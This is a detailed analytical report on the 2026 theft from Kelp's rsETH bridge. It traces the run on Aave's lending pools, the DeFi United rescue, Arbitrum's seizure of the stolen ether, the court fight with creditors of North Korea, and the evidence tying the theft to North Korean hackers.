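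Most of this bad debt would have come from other people's loans. Applying the same cuts to the attackers' eight positions leaves a shortfall of roughly $15 million in the first scenario and $47 million in the second, in which their biggest loan, on Ethereum, would have remained fully secured. The rest would have come from customers who had borrowed close to the limit against rsETH, often in the loops described earlier, and who would have had no reason to repay a loan worth more than its collateral. Cipolaro counts the attackers' $190 million of WETH, minus whatever their collateral fetches, as Aave's loss, which leaves out the larger shortfall on other customers' loans.

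A user on Aave's forum suggested a third approach, in which Kelp would reissue rsETH according to balances just before the theft. This would have restored honest holders' balances but left Aave with worthless collateral against the whole $193 million.

Forum users argued for days about which outcome was fair. Some users on Ethereum said that people on L2s had accepted the risk of a bridge in return for lower fees. Others answered that Kelp had sold rsETH as one token with equal rights everywhere. One participant repeatedly asked for the passage in Kelp's terms that granted those rights, but nobody in the exchange produced it or a passage that ranked L2 holders lower. Participants also tended to confuse people who held rsETH on an L2 with people who had lent WETH there. The lenders had not chosen Kelp's bridge, and one on Arbitrum wrote that they had moved their ether over Arbitrum's own bridge.

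On 21 April Arbitrum's Security Council froze 30,766 of the attackers' ether. Aave then recalculated, assuming the frozen ether would go back into rsETH's backing, and its bad debt estimates fell to $62.4 million and $162.5 million. In the first scenario the cut to each token shrinks by only about a quarter, from 15% to roughly 11%, but the bad debt halves because the cushions absorb the first several percent in either case. Other protocols eventually covered the shortfall through a joint rescue.

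### How the run emptied the pools

At 17:00 UTC on 18 April, half an hour before the theft, depositors could withdraw $689 million of WETH from Aave's main Ethereum market. By 19:00, they could withdraw $1.5 million. These figures come from *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*, an hour-by-hour account by the blockchain data company Glassnode.

The attackers' loans on Ethereum came to about $122 million, or 18% of the WETH available at 17:00. Depositors withdrew most of the rest. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, withdrew about 65,584 ether (about $150 million) from Aave that day, more than the attackers borrowed from the same market.

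Depositors had good reason to leave even if they owned no rsETH, because everyone in a pool shares its bad debt and nobody yet knew how large the loss would be. One depositor on Linea was earning about 1% a year, so leaving Aave for a week would mean losing interest worth 0.02% of the deposit. Leaving made sense even for someone who thought a loss unlikely, because that interest was small compared with a possible loss of 1.5%, let alone 71%.

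Each withdrawal also left the remaining depositors with a larger share of any loss. In Aave's first scenario, the Ethereum pool would lose 39,571 of its 2,577,716 WETH, or 1.54%. If half the deposits left before anyone settled the loss, the other half would lose 3.07%.

Economists have studied this problem in banks since a 1983 paper by Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig, which *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) applies to DeFi lending. When a bank promises withdrawals at any time but lends the money for longer, depositors stay if they expect the others to stay and run if they expect the others to leave. Deposit insurance or a lender of last resort can prevent a run.

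Aave had a kind of insurance called Umbrella, which pays depositors extra interest for agreeing to take the first losses, but it was too small. Its WETH fund held about $54 million and covered only Ethereum, and by 20 April its depositors had given notice to withdraw 80% of that money. According to ForkLog, Aave first said that Umbrella would cover any deficit, then softened this to "exploring avenues for compensation". The change gave depositors who noticed it another reason to withdraw.

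Once the WETH had gone, the run spread to stablecoins. Someone with $100 of WETH stuck in Aave could borrow, say, $80 of USDC against it. If depositors later lost less than 20%, the borrower would do better to repay the loan and recover the WETH. Otherwise, the borrower could keep the $80. Glassnode cites a total of about $300 million for such loans. Available USDT and USDC fell by $835 million in the hour to 19:00 alone, so the loans cannot explain most of the drain, and stablecoin depositors must have been withdrawing as well.

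By 05:00 the next morning those pools were practically empty too. Cipolaro found that interest on USDT and USDC loans rose from about 3.5% to 14% within 48 hours and was still at that level a week later. A company that had borrowed dollars against bitcoin therefore saw its interest costs quadruple because of a token it may never have used. Deposits of the two stablecoins fell from $7.65 billion to $3.96 billion in five days.

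Estimates of the total outflow over two days range from Glassnode's $8.45 billion to the $10 billion in Bloomberg's *DeFi Rescue Hurts Anti-Wall Street Pitch After $10 Billion Run* (2026). The higher figure may include the fall in ether's price, because Cipolaro gives a similar figure for the decline in the dollar value of Aave's deposits.

Aave was fortunate that ether fell by only about 4% in the first day. Liquidators who seize WETH collateral normally receive WETH, but when the pool is empty they can get only a receipt for it, which is much less attractive, so few would have wanted to act. Aave estimated that a 25% fall in ether would push $147 million of ordinary loans on Ethereum into liquidation, and that a 50% fall would push $940 million.

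### Aave's freezes and rate cuts

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 April, 17:35 | Kelp's bridge pays the attackers |
| 18:21 | Kelp pauses its contracts |
| 18:52 | Aave starts freezing rsETH in all its markets |
| 19:00 | Withdrawable WETH on Ethereum is down to $1.5 million |
| 19 April, 02:28 | Aave freezes WETH on Ethereum, Arbitrum, Base, Mantle and Linea |
| About 14:30 | Aave cuts the interest rate on WETH loans on the four L2s |
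| 20 April, about 05:00 | Aave cuts the WETH rate on Ethereum |
| 21 April | Aave reopens WETH deposits on Ethereum |

Aave's incident report dates the WETH freeze a day later than Glassnode does, at about 02:00 on 20 April, and Cipolaro repeats that date. Glassnode's date is correct, because Aave announced the freeze in the third post of the forum thread *rsETH incident*, and the 26th post, by Pablo (2026), was already up at 11:35 on 19 April.

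The first freeze, 31 minutes after Kelp's pause, stopped new deposits of rsETH and new loans against it. It came too late to stop the attackers' borrowing, but it prevented other holders from depositing damaged rsETH on Aave and borrowing against it in the same way. In its first notice that evening, which opens *rsETH incident* (2026), Aave assured users that all pools were "safe and fully operational". By 19:00, WETH depositors on Ethereum could withdraw almost nothing.

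The WETH freeze blocked new loans against WETH, which protected stablecoin depositors from WETH depositors who wanted to exit by borrowing stablecoins against their WETH. It also blocked new WETH deposits, the main way the pool could have refilled. It did not block withdrawals, which had stopped seven hours earlier because the pool was empty. One forum user's description of the choice as a zero-sum game between stablecoin and WETH depositors is roughly accurate.

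The rate cuts were harder to defend, because depositors needed borrowers to repay and a lower rate gave borrowers less reason to do so. On the L2s, Aave lowered the top rate on WETH loans to 3%, from between 8.5% and 10.5%. It said this would keep leveraged positions viable, mostly those of people who had borrowed WETH against staked ether and would lose money at the higher rate. A user in *rsETH incident* replied that the cut would make liquidity "even more difficult to get", and others had already asked for a higher rate.

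Aave had time to try higher rates for a week or two. It may have feared that they would push those borrowers into liquidation, and forced sales of staked ether could have caused further losses. But even at 10.5% a year, interest alone takes more than three months to use up a 3% margin, though some loans had thinner margins.

The argument resumed when Aave reopened WETH deposits on Ethereum. The Defiant's *Aave Partially Unfreezes WETH After Kelp Bridge Exploit* reports that the head of strategy at Spark, a rival lender, called the low rates an almost risk-free invitation to loop. Holders of staked ether could borrow newly deposited WETH before ordinary depositors could withdraw it.

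Some depositors wanted Aave to stop withdrawals altogether, since everyone who got out left a larger share of the bad debt to the rest. Users with bots could withdraw newly repaid funds within seconds, faster than ordinary savers could. Other depositors wanted their money out. One user could sell receipts for deposits on Arbitrum and Base only at a loss of more than 50%, about twice the loss that Aave's worse scenario implied for those pools.

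The freeze lasted longer on the L2s, which many depositors took as a sign that Aave meant to sacrifice them. In a later proposal, *WETH Unfreeze and LTV Restoration Across Aave V3 Instances*, Aave moved to end the remaining restrictions once the rescue had made enough progress.

Aave also recommended pausing Umbrella's WETH fund so that people who had given notice to withdraw couldn't leave before anyone knew the size of the loss. Some members objected that they had insured Aave against market crashes and had never agreed to cover losses from someone else's bridge. Others were willing to pay if the rules required it, but objected that Aave had advertised automatic cover without votes or manual intervention. The second objection is stronger, because insurance that managers can switch off when a claim arrives is worth less to depositors, and a pause would also have stopped the insurers from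 withdrawing.

### Compound, SparkLend, Fluid and Morpho

The attackers borrowed about $39 million from Compound, another large lender, and less than $1 million from a smaller one called Euler, according to PeckShield figures cited by Glassnode. Compound reacted more bluntly than Aave, pausing its USDC, wstETH and WETH markets, including withdrawals, by 19:07 UTC. KPK's *rsETH Exploit* says that KPK, which manages money for the exchange Balancer, received its first alert at 18:54. Thirteen minutes later, before KPK could act, Balancer's deposits at Compound were stuck. A pause like this stops a run and protects slower depositors, but it locks everyone in. *Deep Dive* (SanSights, 2026) reports that Compound's governance later liquidated the attackers' collateral there.

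SparkLend had stopped accepting rsETH as collateral in late January, the same month that Aave's members were considering the proposal to let people on Ethereum borrow WETH against rsETH. Glassnode found that SparkLend lost nothing and gained deposits from people leaving Aave. Fluid, another lender, accepted rsETH, but the PeckShield figures that Glassnode cites include no loans from Fluid to the attackers.

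Morpho keeps each type of collateral in a separate market, so a lender there can choose whether to accept rsETH. It lost about $1 million, in two of roughly 500 vaults. Many commentators concluded that separate markets are safer, and they were for lenders who avoided rsETH. But the comparison with Aave somewhat overstates Morpho's safety. A forum user noticed that Morpho's own rsETH market had also run out of WETH, and suggested that it had been too small to be worth robbing.

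Deposits across DeFi fell from about $99.5 billion to $85.2 billion on 18 and 19 April, according to *The Day a $292M KelpDAO Bridge Exploit Turned Into a $14B DeFi Stress Test* (Kirui, 2026). An Aave user divided a similar figure by the amount stolen and called the result a contagion ratio of 45 to 1. The ratio is misleading because most of the $14 billion drop was money that people had withdrawn and still owned. Double counting in the totals also exaggerated the fall.

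The prices of competing restaked tokens barely moved against ether, so traders evidently believed the problem was specific to Kelp. Aave's WETH depositors could not act on the same belief, because they could not exit the loans backed by rsETH while staying in the others.

### Whether Aave worked as designed

Aave wrote that its contracts, oracles and liquidations "functioned as designed throughout" and that its risk management "performed as intended". In a report described in Stocktwits' *DeFi Hack Shakes Crypto Confidence*, the bank Standard Chartered likened the episode to a bank run but also said that DeFi protocols had behaved as designed. Aave's first claim is correct. Nobody has found a bug in its code, and interest rates and withdrawals followed the published rules.

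The oracle also worked as designed, reporting Kelp's official exchange rate between rsETH and ether rather than the market price. This protects borrowers from liquidation during a brief panic and is sensible for a token with reliable backing, but it meant that Aave kept valuing rsETH in full after the bridge had lost its reserves. Glassnode says the attackers were not liquidated because, at the oracle's price, their loans never crossed the 95% threshold. That is a better explanation than Cipolaro's, which blames the empty WETH pool, because a liquidator would have received rsETH, which Aave had in abundance.

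The second half of the claim is much weaker, because people at Aave had chosen the terms on which it accepted rsETH. Customers could borrow up to 93% of their rsETH's value and faced liquidation at 95%, though critics often give 95% as the borrowing limit, as does Aave's own report. *Arbitrum eMode Update* (TokenLogic, 2025) had already proposed the same limits for Arbitrum the previous July. The January proposal extended WETH borrowing to Ethereum, where the pool was by far the deepest.

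Two risk advisers reviewed that proposal. LlamaRisk found "minimal incremental risk" and noted that similar settings already existed on other blockchains. Chaos Labs noted that the price of rsETH had stayed within about 0.4% of its proper value for twelve months. That is good evidence about ordinary price swings but not about the risk of a theft from the bridge, which, according to Cipolaro, nobody at Aave assessed. Chaos Labs resigned as Aave's risk manager on 6 April, twelve days before the theft, but its departure is unlikely to explain the settings because it had already approved them.

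A lower borrowing limit would have helped Aave much more if the collateral lost 15% of its value than if L2 tokens kept only 26% of theirs. Cipolaro gives limits of 75% at Fluid and 72% at SparkLend. At 75%, the attackers could have borrowed $98.3 million against their largest position, and the collateral would still have been worth $111 million after the 15% cut, so Aave would have lost nothing on that loan. In the second scenario, a 75% limit would still have left a large shortfall on Arbitrum and Mantle. Aave needed either a small cap on the total amount of rsETH it would accept there or a refusal to take the bridged version at all. One forum critic said the cap on Ethereum alone was 530,000 rsETH, or 84% of all the rsETH that Kelp had issued.

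Aave eventually liquidated the attackers' loans. Its members first had to approve a temporary change to the oracle's price for rsETH, according to The Block's *Aave liquidates Kelp DAO attacker's remaining rsETH positions*.

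## The rescue of rsETH and the fight over the frozen ether

Other DeFi projects paid to repair rsETH, so Aave's depositors did not have to absorb the bad debt. Their coalition, DeFi United, had pledges of more than $300 million within ten days of the theft, and Kelp's bridge began to reopen in mid-May. The coalition had also counted on about $71 million of ether that the Arbitrum network had taken back from the attackers. But people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea also claimed that ether, and the dispute went to a federal court in New York.

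### How Arbitrum moved the ether without the key

Two days after the theft, the attackers still had 30,766 ether in an account on Arbitrum. The ether was worth almost exactly what they had borrowed from Aave there, so they had apparently left all of it in place. Arbitrum's Security Council took it at 03:26 UTC on 21 April, nearly 58 hours after the theft. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* gives this time as 11:26 p.m. on 20 April in New York. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) gives the same hour a day later, which must be a mistake, because The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared an hour after the earlier time.

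Normally, only the holder of an account's private key can move its ether. The council bypassed this restriction by temporarily replacing the Inbox, a contract on Ethereum that passes messages to Arbitrum. Nine of the council's twelve members can make such a replacement. The new version could send messages in someone else's name, and the council used it to send Arbitrum an instruction that appeared to come from the attackers, then restored the original contract. The instruction transferred the ether to a holding address that only a further decision by Arbitrum's governance can unlock.

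The council did all of this in one atomic transaction, in which either every step takes effect or none does, so nobody else had a chance to use the altered Inbox. According to *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, an analysis by the London law firm Travers Smith, the sequence took a single Ethereum block and caused no interruption on Arbitrum. The council recovered part of the stolen money with a forged message, which is also how the attackers had robbed Kelp.

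Law enforcement had given the council information about the attackers' identity. One council member said the council acted after "countless hours of debates", which probably explain much of the delay. On Arbitrum's forum, one user wrote that a freeze within hours would show that the system worked, while a delay of days would be a reason to review it. The delay lasted 58 hours, and Arbitrum was lucky, since the attackers could have moved the ether at any point in that time.

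### Whether a network with this power is decentralized

Most people who replied on the forum approved of the freeze. One pointed out that the Security Council was "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT", and Arbitrum's governance documents do list its members. Several supporters also asked what would stop the council from using the same power in a less clear case. They wanted published rules on who may request a freeze, what justifies one and how soon a vote must follow.

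Another user praised the council for acting within a "narrow scope", which it did, but its power extends beyond that action. Robby Greenfield, who also supported the freeze, noted that the altered Inbox could impersonate any address and that nothing prevents the council from adding the same function again for another purpose.

Travers Smith compares the freeze with two earlier cases. In 2016 a thief took 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO, and most of the Ethereum community agreed to rewrite the ledger to return it. People who objected kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. In 2023 the High Court in London ordered the company behind Oasis, a DeFi application, to use a flaw in its own contracts to recover money from a bridge hack. Unlike the accidental flaw at Oasis, Arbitrum's ability to move customers' assets was part of its design, although Travers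 Smith suspects that many users did not know about it.

The comparison with The DAO is less flattering to Arbitrum, because Ethereum's users could choose which version of the ledger to follow, whereas the Security Council decided for everyone. Nine council members acting together can take an Arbitrum user's ether, though no single member can. That is much more protection than Drift's customers had, since two of five signers were enough there, but much less than the slogan "not your keys, not your coins" suggests.

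If a small group can move anyone's assets, a court can also order it to do so. Travers Smith warned at the end of April that people who govern such networks might face competing claims, and the first claimants came forward the next day.

### What DeFi United raised

A bridge with too few tokens to back its claims can recover if someone adds tokens or destroys some of the claims, and DeFi United did both. In the earlier example of 100 claims backed by 26 tokens, the bridge needs 74 more tokens. If the thief holds 24 of the claims and the rescuers seize and destroy them, 76 claims are left and the bridge needs only 50 more tokens.

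The bridge holds rsETH rather than ether, so the coalition planned to deposit its ether with Kelp and place the newly issued rsETH in the bridge. It would do this in several batches because LayerZero and Kelp had only just introduced their new security measures, according to The Block's *DeFi United unveils plan to restore rsETH* (2026). Another theft from the bridge would then take one batch instead of the whole fund.

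AMBCrypto, citing Aave's governance forum, reported that the gap had fallen from 163,183 ether to 75,081. The larger number roughly equals the total value of all rsETH claims on other blockchains. The tokens still in the bridge and the ether frozen on Arbitrum account for about 74,000 of the 88,000-ether difference, so the smaller number already depended on the frozen ether being available.

Reports often described the fund as money raised, but it combined several kinds of support:

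| Source | Ether | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Mantle | 30,000 | A credit facility, so a loan |
| Aave's members | 25,000 | A contribution that needed their vote |
| Joseph Lubin and Consensys | Up to 30,000 | A pledge |
| Other early contributors | About 14,570 | Contributions and pledges |
| Ether frozen on Arbitrum | 30,766 | Money taken back from the attackers |

Lubin co-founded Ethereum and runs the software company Consensys. Whale Alert's *Aave challenges $71M freeze, seeks fast ruling* (2026) reports their pledge. The other contributors included Aave's founder, Stani Kulechov, and the DeFi services Lido, Ether.fi and Ethena.

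In early May, The Block's *Aave fights court-ordered $73 million ETH freeze* put the total at more than 137,700 ether, or nearly $327 million, "pending the release of the frozen ETH and other protocol votes". This wording suggests that the total included the frozen ether. Without it, the fund had

$$137{,}700 - 30{,}766 \approx 107{,}000$$

ether, worth about $254 million, and at least some of that was a loan. DeFi United was still a remarkable effort for an industry with no deposit insurance and no central bank. It depended on donors who stood to lose a lot if Aave failed, so it is not much of a precedent for a smaller lender. Carrot's customers received no such help.

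### Liquidating the attackers' loans

The coalition also had to deal with the attackers' eight loans on Aave. The loans still looked sound at the oracle's price for rsETH, so Aave's members voted to lower that price temporarily.

A price cut of 2.6% would have allowed liquidators to act on the largest loan, of about $121 million, but at that price they would have needed about as much WETH as the attackers had borrowed. According to The Block, Aave wanted the change to create a deficit, which required a deeper cut. If the oracle valued all the collateral for that loan at $1 million, for example, a liquidator could repay about $1 million and take all of the collateral, leaving roughly $120 million of unsecured debt. The pool would have a temporary deficit, but the rescuers would have the rsETH.

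Under the plan published in late April, a multisig controlled by DeFi United would receive the seized rsETH, redeem it for ether through Kelp and use the ether to cover the deficit. At rsETH's official price, the attackers' collateral was worth $28.2 million (about 12,200 ether) more than their loans, which is close to the plan's estimate of roughly 13,000 ether recovered on Aave. The estimate made sense only if rsETH returned to its official price, so the liquidation depended on refilling the bridge. The Block reported that Compound planned a similar liquidation and expected to recover about 16,776 ether.

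Announcing the plan in advance was risky, because the attackers could have interfered before voting ended and forced Aave to liquidate them in several steps. A user on Aave's forum noticed that somebody had cancelled the first proposal and resubmitted it, and complained that the slow process "can literally kill retail".

Aave liquidated the positions on 6 May and then restored the oracle. It said the process had not affected other users, including depositors in Umbrella, its insurance fund. The proposal had protected those depositors from paying for the deficit, and donors covered the loss instead.

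After the liquidation, Thaddeus Pinakiewicz, a researcher at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, estimated that the fund still needed about 10% more ether, according to Index.vn.

### Whether rsETH is fully backed again

By 11 May the coalition had changed its plan for the seized rsETH. It would put the tokens seized on Ethereum straight into the bridge, presumably to avoid redeeming them for ether and then converting other ether into rsETH. It would burn (permanently destroy) the tokens seized on Arbitrum. Kelp also had to cancel the bridge message that would otherwise have released the same amount on Ethereum.

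Aave put the first 25,000 rsETH into the bridge on 13 May, which reopened transfers between blockchains, according to a report carried by the exchange MEXC. CryptoNinjas' *Kelp DAO Restores 116K rsETH as Aave Confirms Full Recovery* puts the full refill at more than 116,000 rsETH, and AMBCrypto's *Aave restores lending activity as rsETH recovery refills 117K tokens* puts it at about 117,000. Index.vn gives 17,132, probably a typo for 117,132.

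April's figures make it possible to check whether that was enough. Two days after the theft, there were 152,577 claims on other blockchains. The attackers had pledged at most 36,567 rsETH on Arbitrum, and burning that amount leaves

$$152{,}577 - 36{,}567 = 116{,}010$$

claims. The refill was therefore about enough to back every remaining claim. Kelp said that rsETH was fully backed on Ethereum and on the Layer 2s, and Aave confirmed a full recovery. Both had an interest in saying so, but the arithmetic supports them.

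Aave later let customers borrow against WETH again on Ethereum and the affected L2s. Depositors who waited got all of their money back, but no compensation for what the delay had cost them. Some could not wait, and anyone who sold receipts for stuck deposits at a discount took a permanent loss. Someone with ether stuck on Base wrote in May that their loans were "starting to get risky" and asked Aave to lower the interest or let them switch to a cheaper loan. On Arbitrum's forum, a delegate, who votes on behalf of other token holders, asked whether the rescue fund could pay for the extra interest. The plan covered the missing backing and the bad debt but included no commitment to pay that interest.

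### The creditors' claim

On the evening of 1 May, the law firm Gerstein Harrow served a restraining notice on Arbitrum DAO, the body of token holders that governs the network. It did so partly by posting the notice in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, where delegates were discussing whether to give the frozen ether to DeFi United. The notice forbade them to move the ether and warned that disobeying would be contempt of court.

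The firm acted for people who had won three judgments against North Korea in American courts and had not managed to collect:

| Case | Year of judgment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Calderon-Cardona | 2010 | $378 million |
| Kim | 2015 | $330 million |
| Kaplan | 2016 | $169 million |

These total about $877 million before interest, although Law360's *Kim et al v. The Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025) gives $696 million. According to DL News, Han Kim and Yong Kim are relatives of a South Korean clergyman whom North Korean agents abducted in 2000 and presumably killed.

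Under New York law, such a notice covers property in which the debtor has an interest. The creditors argued that the ether was North Korean property because investigators had publicly blamed the Lazarus Group for the theft and the group works for North Korea. This argument holds only if the attribution is correct and the hackers acquired some right to the ether.

Aave disputed the second step. In an emergency motion filed on 4 May, its American company, Aave LLC, argued that a thief does not own what he steals. According to Protos' *Aave dismisses restraining notice for rescued funds as ‘finders keepers’*, the company compared the creditors' theory to "finders' keepers" and said that even under that rule the ether would belong to the Arbitrum community, which had found it last.

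The principle is sound, but it is harder to apply here because the attackers stole rsETH from Kelp's bridge and then used a loan from Aave to get the ether. In sales of goods, American law gives a thief no title, while someone who obtains goods by fraud may get a title that the victim can cancel. The creditors could argue that a fraudulent loan is more like obtaining goods by fraud, and that it left North Korea with some interest in the ether. Aave's position still seems stronger, because a creditor normally gets no better right than the debtor had, and North Korea's right would rest on a loan it never meant to repay.

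It was also unclear who rightfully owned the ether. A delegate who answered the creditors on the forum said it belonged to rsETH depositors, while Aave told the court that it came from Aave's users. Aave's account fits the amounts better, since the frozen ether matches what Aave lent the attackers on Arbitrum. In practice both groups wanted rsETH to recover its value, because Aave's depositors would get their money back only if the rsETH behind their loans did so.

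The same delegate also objected to the notice on moral grounds, arguing that it made people whom North Korea had just robbed pay North Korea's debts. The creditors were victims too, and there was not enough ether to pay both groups. The creditors had been waiting for ten to sixteen years, and North Korea rarely leaves money where an American court can reach it.

Aave wanted the creditors to post a bond of at least $300 million if the judge kept the notice in place, according to The Defiant. That was more than four times the value of the ether. Aave argued that the freeze was causing damage far beyond that value, and the New York statute does make creditors liable to the true owner for harm caused by a wrongful restraint. But Coin Insider's *NY Judge Delays Aave Bid to Unlock $71M in ETH* reports that Judge Margaret Garnett found Aave had not yet fully shown how its users would suffer "compounding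 losses". She asked both sides for more arguments and set a hearing for 5 June.

### What the order of 8 May allowed

Meanwhile, Arbitrum's delegates backed releasing the ether in a preliminary vote, with 90.96% support, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026). One delegate abstained because of the legal risk, and several pointed out that the proposal protected the Arbitrum Foundation and the Security Council from legal costs but did not clearly protect delegates.

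Garnett removed most of that risk on 8 May. She allowed Arbitrum to vote on sending the ether to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC and ruled that nobody who voted or helped with the transfer would violate the notice. In return, the restraint would still apply to the ether after the transfer. Aave LLC would have to hold it as though the creditors had served the company directly, and could not spend, lend or distribute any of it without the court's permission. *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH* correctly called the ruling procedural, because Garnett did not decide who owned the ether or resolve the demand for a bond.

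Three days later, Aave Labs, KelpDAO and colleagues (2026), in *[Constitutional] AIP* amended the proposal to match. The original recipient was a multisig that needed three of four signatures, with signers from Aave, Kelp, Ether.fi and the security firm Certora. One forum user objected that Aave LLC was "a much easier entity to control and sue" and suggested putting the ether directly into the bridge, which the order did not permit. The arrangement suited the creditors for the same reason, since they would otherwise have had to enforce a judgment against thousands of token holders.

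The binding vote was due to open on 15 May, according to MEXC. It remains unclear whether Arbitrum completed the transfer and how Garnett ruled after the June hearing. The restraining notice expires by law a year after it was served, in early May 2027, unless the court ends it sooner. The creditors also served three writs of execution, which are orders to seize property, not just freeze it.

Aave and its partners went ahead with the rescue without waiting for the court, planning to borrow replacement funds so that Aave's users would not have to wait either. They can repay that loan with the frozen ether if Aave wins, but will have to find the money elsewhere if the creditors win. In early December ether traded at about $1,579, so the 30,766 ether was worth roughly $49 million, down from $71 million when the council seized it.

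### The second freeze

Users had asked when Arbitrum would use its power again, and it did so within about six months. At 00:08 UTC on 30 October, after the theft from Binance, the Security Council froze 8,426 ether and 74.56 million ARB, Arbitrum's governance token. Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets* reports that Binance applied on 5 November for their return, and that the proposed transfer relies on the same kind of temporary change to the Inbox.

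The terms seem to reflect what happened in May. Binance agreed to cover, without limit, the legal costs of the Arbitrum Foundation, the Security Council and Offchain Labs, the company that develops Arbitrum. Arbitrum would not deliver the assets while a court order blocked the transfer, and Binance would hand them over if a court later decided they belonged to someone else. A court in Abu Dhabi had already issued an injunction on 18 November that named the Arbitrum Foundation among the parties holding the assets.

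The binding vote was due to close on 4 December. It had passed its quorum of 150 million ARB, with 160.6 million in favour, according to CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026).

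## Why investigators blame North Korea, and where the money went

The creditors' claim to the frozen ether is valid only if North Korea carried out the Kelp theft. It very probably did, and very probably robbed Drift too. Mandiant, Google's security company, investigated both break-ins and blamed North Korean hackers each time. Firms that trace cryptocurrency reached the same conclusion from the public ledgers. But most of these investigators blame a different North Korean group for each theft, and some reports wrongly attribute both to the same group.

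Investigators check infected computers for traces of malicious software, servers and habits they know from earlier break-ins. They also trace money on the blockchain, back to whoever paid for the preparations and forward to wherever the proceeds went. The backward trace is usually more useful, because a thief who pays expenses with money from an earlier robbery probably has some connection to the earlier robbers, while anyone can copy another group's way of laundering money.

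### The Bybit theft of 2025

Most comparisons are with the February 2025 theft of about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit. According to Fortune (2026), which cites the FBI, the hackers compromised the laptop of a software developer at an outside platform that Bybit relied on, took the developer's credentials and then stole the funds. The platform was Safe, whose wallet software Bybit's staff used to approve transfers.

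The FBI blamed North Korea for the Bybit theft within days, in *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (26 February 2025). It calls the hackers TraderTraitor. Mandiant calls the same group UNC4899, where "UNC" is short for "uncategorized", its label for a cluster of break-ins that look like one team's work. LayerZero Labs says the group is aligned with the Reconnaissance General Bureau, a North Korean intelligence agency, and is mainly interested in money, although it can also spy.

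Both April thefts partly resemble the Bybit theft. Kelp's attackers also got in through the laptop of a developer at a supplier, and Drift's attackers probably also got signers to approve something other than what they thought they were signing. The resemblance is only a weak reason to suspect TraderTraitor, because the Bybit method had been public for more than a year and any capable team could have copied it.

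### The evidence in the Kelp case

Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which LayerZero hired after the theft, have high confidence that North Korea was responsible but only medium confidence that the hackers belonged to TraderTraitor. The body of LayerZero Labs' May report includes both judgements, but its executive summary omits the distinction and states that both firms attribute the attack to TraderTraitor, which overstates their certainty.

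The case against TraderTraitor relies heavily on who paid for the attack. The wallet that delivered the forged message was funded through Tornado Cash. Two independent researchers, known as tanuki42 and tayvano, "de-mixed" that money by working out which deposits probably matched which withdrawals. Tornado Cash takes ether only in fixed lots, so the amounts alone do little to link a deposit to a withdrawal. But if somebody deposits seven lots one evening and a new wallet withdraws seven the next morning, the same person is probably behind both. Their matches led to addresses that investigators had already linked to payments for TraderTraitor's infrastructure.

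TRM Labs found two other links. It traced part of the initial funding to a bitcoin wallet that Wu Huihui, a Chinese cryptocurrency broker, controlled in 2018. Prosecutors indicted Wu in 2023 for laundering money that the Lazarus Group had stolen. TRM traced other funds more directly to the hack of the exchange BTCTurk, which it counts as a recent TraderTraitor theft.

The BTCTurk link is the stronger evidence of the two links. A broker has many customers, and money that went through Wu's wallet in 2018 had eight years to change hands. The proceeds of the more recent BTCTurk theft had much less time to reach an unrelated person. But this link depends on TRM having attributed the BTCTurk theft correctly. Tracing firms often attribute a new theft partly by connecting it to an old one, so a mistake in the old case can carry over.

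LayerZero had a motive to welcome the conclusion that North Korea was responsible, since losing to a state's best hackers is less embarrassing than losing to an ordinary criminal. That motive doesn't explain TRM's findings, because LayerZero doesn't list TRM among the firms it hired. Forensic work on the servers and several funding traces all lead to North Korea, so the Kelp attribution is about as strong as a crypto attribution gets without an arrest or a confession.

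### The evidence in the Drift case

The first firms to blame North Korea for the Drift theft had much less evidence. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, thought a North Korean link was most likely because the attackers' transactions, laundering methods and what it called network-level indicators matched earlier cases. At this stage, Elliptic also believed the attackers had probably stolen the administrator's private keys, according to Bitcoinist's *Is Your Crypto Funding Pyonyang?* (2026). Drift's later findings don't fit that theory, so Elliptic made its judgement about North Korea before anyone understood the attack.

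TRM Labs gave a similar list of early indicators: the use of Tornado Cash, the way the money crossed between blockchains, the speed of the laundering and the hour when the attackers created the CarbonVote token. The use of Tornado Cash is weak evidence because thieves of every nationality use it, and the hour is even weaker evidence.

The attackers' first ether started moving at about 9 a.m. Pyongyang time on 12 March, and they created CarbonVote at 9:30. Seoul and Tokyo share that clock, and in California it was late afternoon the day before. Suppose a team in Pyongyang works eight hours a day and the alternative is somebody who might act at any hour. An action in the nine o'clock hour is then only

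$$\frac{1/8}{1/24} = 3$$

times as likely to come from the team as from the other person, and the timing can't separate a hacker in Pyongyang from one in Seoul at all. The thefts themselves fit office hours badly. It was 1:05 a.m. in Pyongyang when the attackers took over Drift, and 2:35 a.m. when Kelp's bridge paid out.

Drift had better evidence by the time it described the fake trading firm. It said with "medium-high confidence" that the attackers were the same people who robbed the lender Radiant Capital in October 2024. The money used to prepare and test the operation traced back to the Radiant attackers, and the false identities overlapped with ones investigators already associated with North Korea. Mandiant had attributed the Radiant theft to a North Korean group it calls UNC4736, which other companies call AppleJeus or Citrine Sleet.

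Two news reports changed Drift's statement slightly. The Hacker News (2026) gave Drift's confidence as "medium", lower than Drift had stated. The Record's *‘It reads like a spy novel’* (2026) bases the link to Radiant on where the stolen money went, while Drift had based it on where the money for the preparations came from. Drift's version is stronger evidence, for the same reason that applies to Kelp.

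Drift says the people who met its staff in person were not North Korean. Michael Barnhart, a former Mandiant investigator who now works at the security firm DTEX, told The Record there were three of them. People close to the investigation believed two had not understood what they were involved in. They suspected the third had infected Drift deliberately, because he wiped his Telegram accounts afterwards. Barnhart compared this with the 2017 murder of Kim Jong-nam, the North Korean leader's half-brother, in which two women smeared nerve agent on his face, thinking they were taking part in a prank show. This account is second-hand, but if it is right, investigators may be able to find and question two people who would have little reason to protect the hackers.

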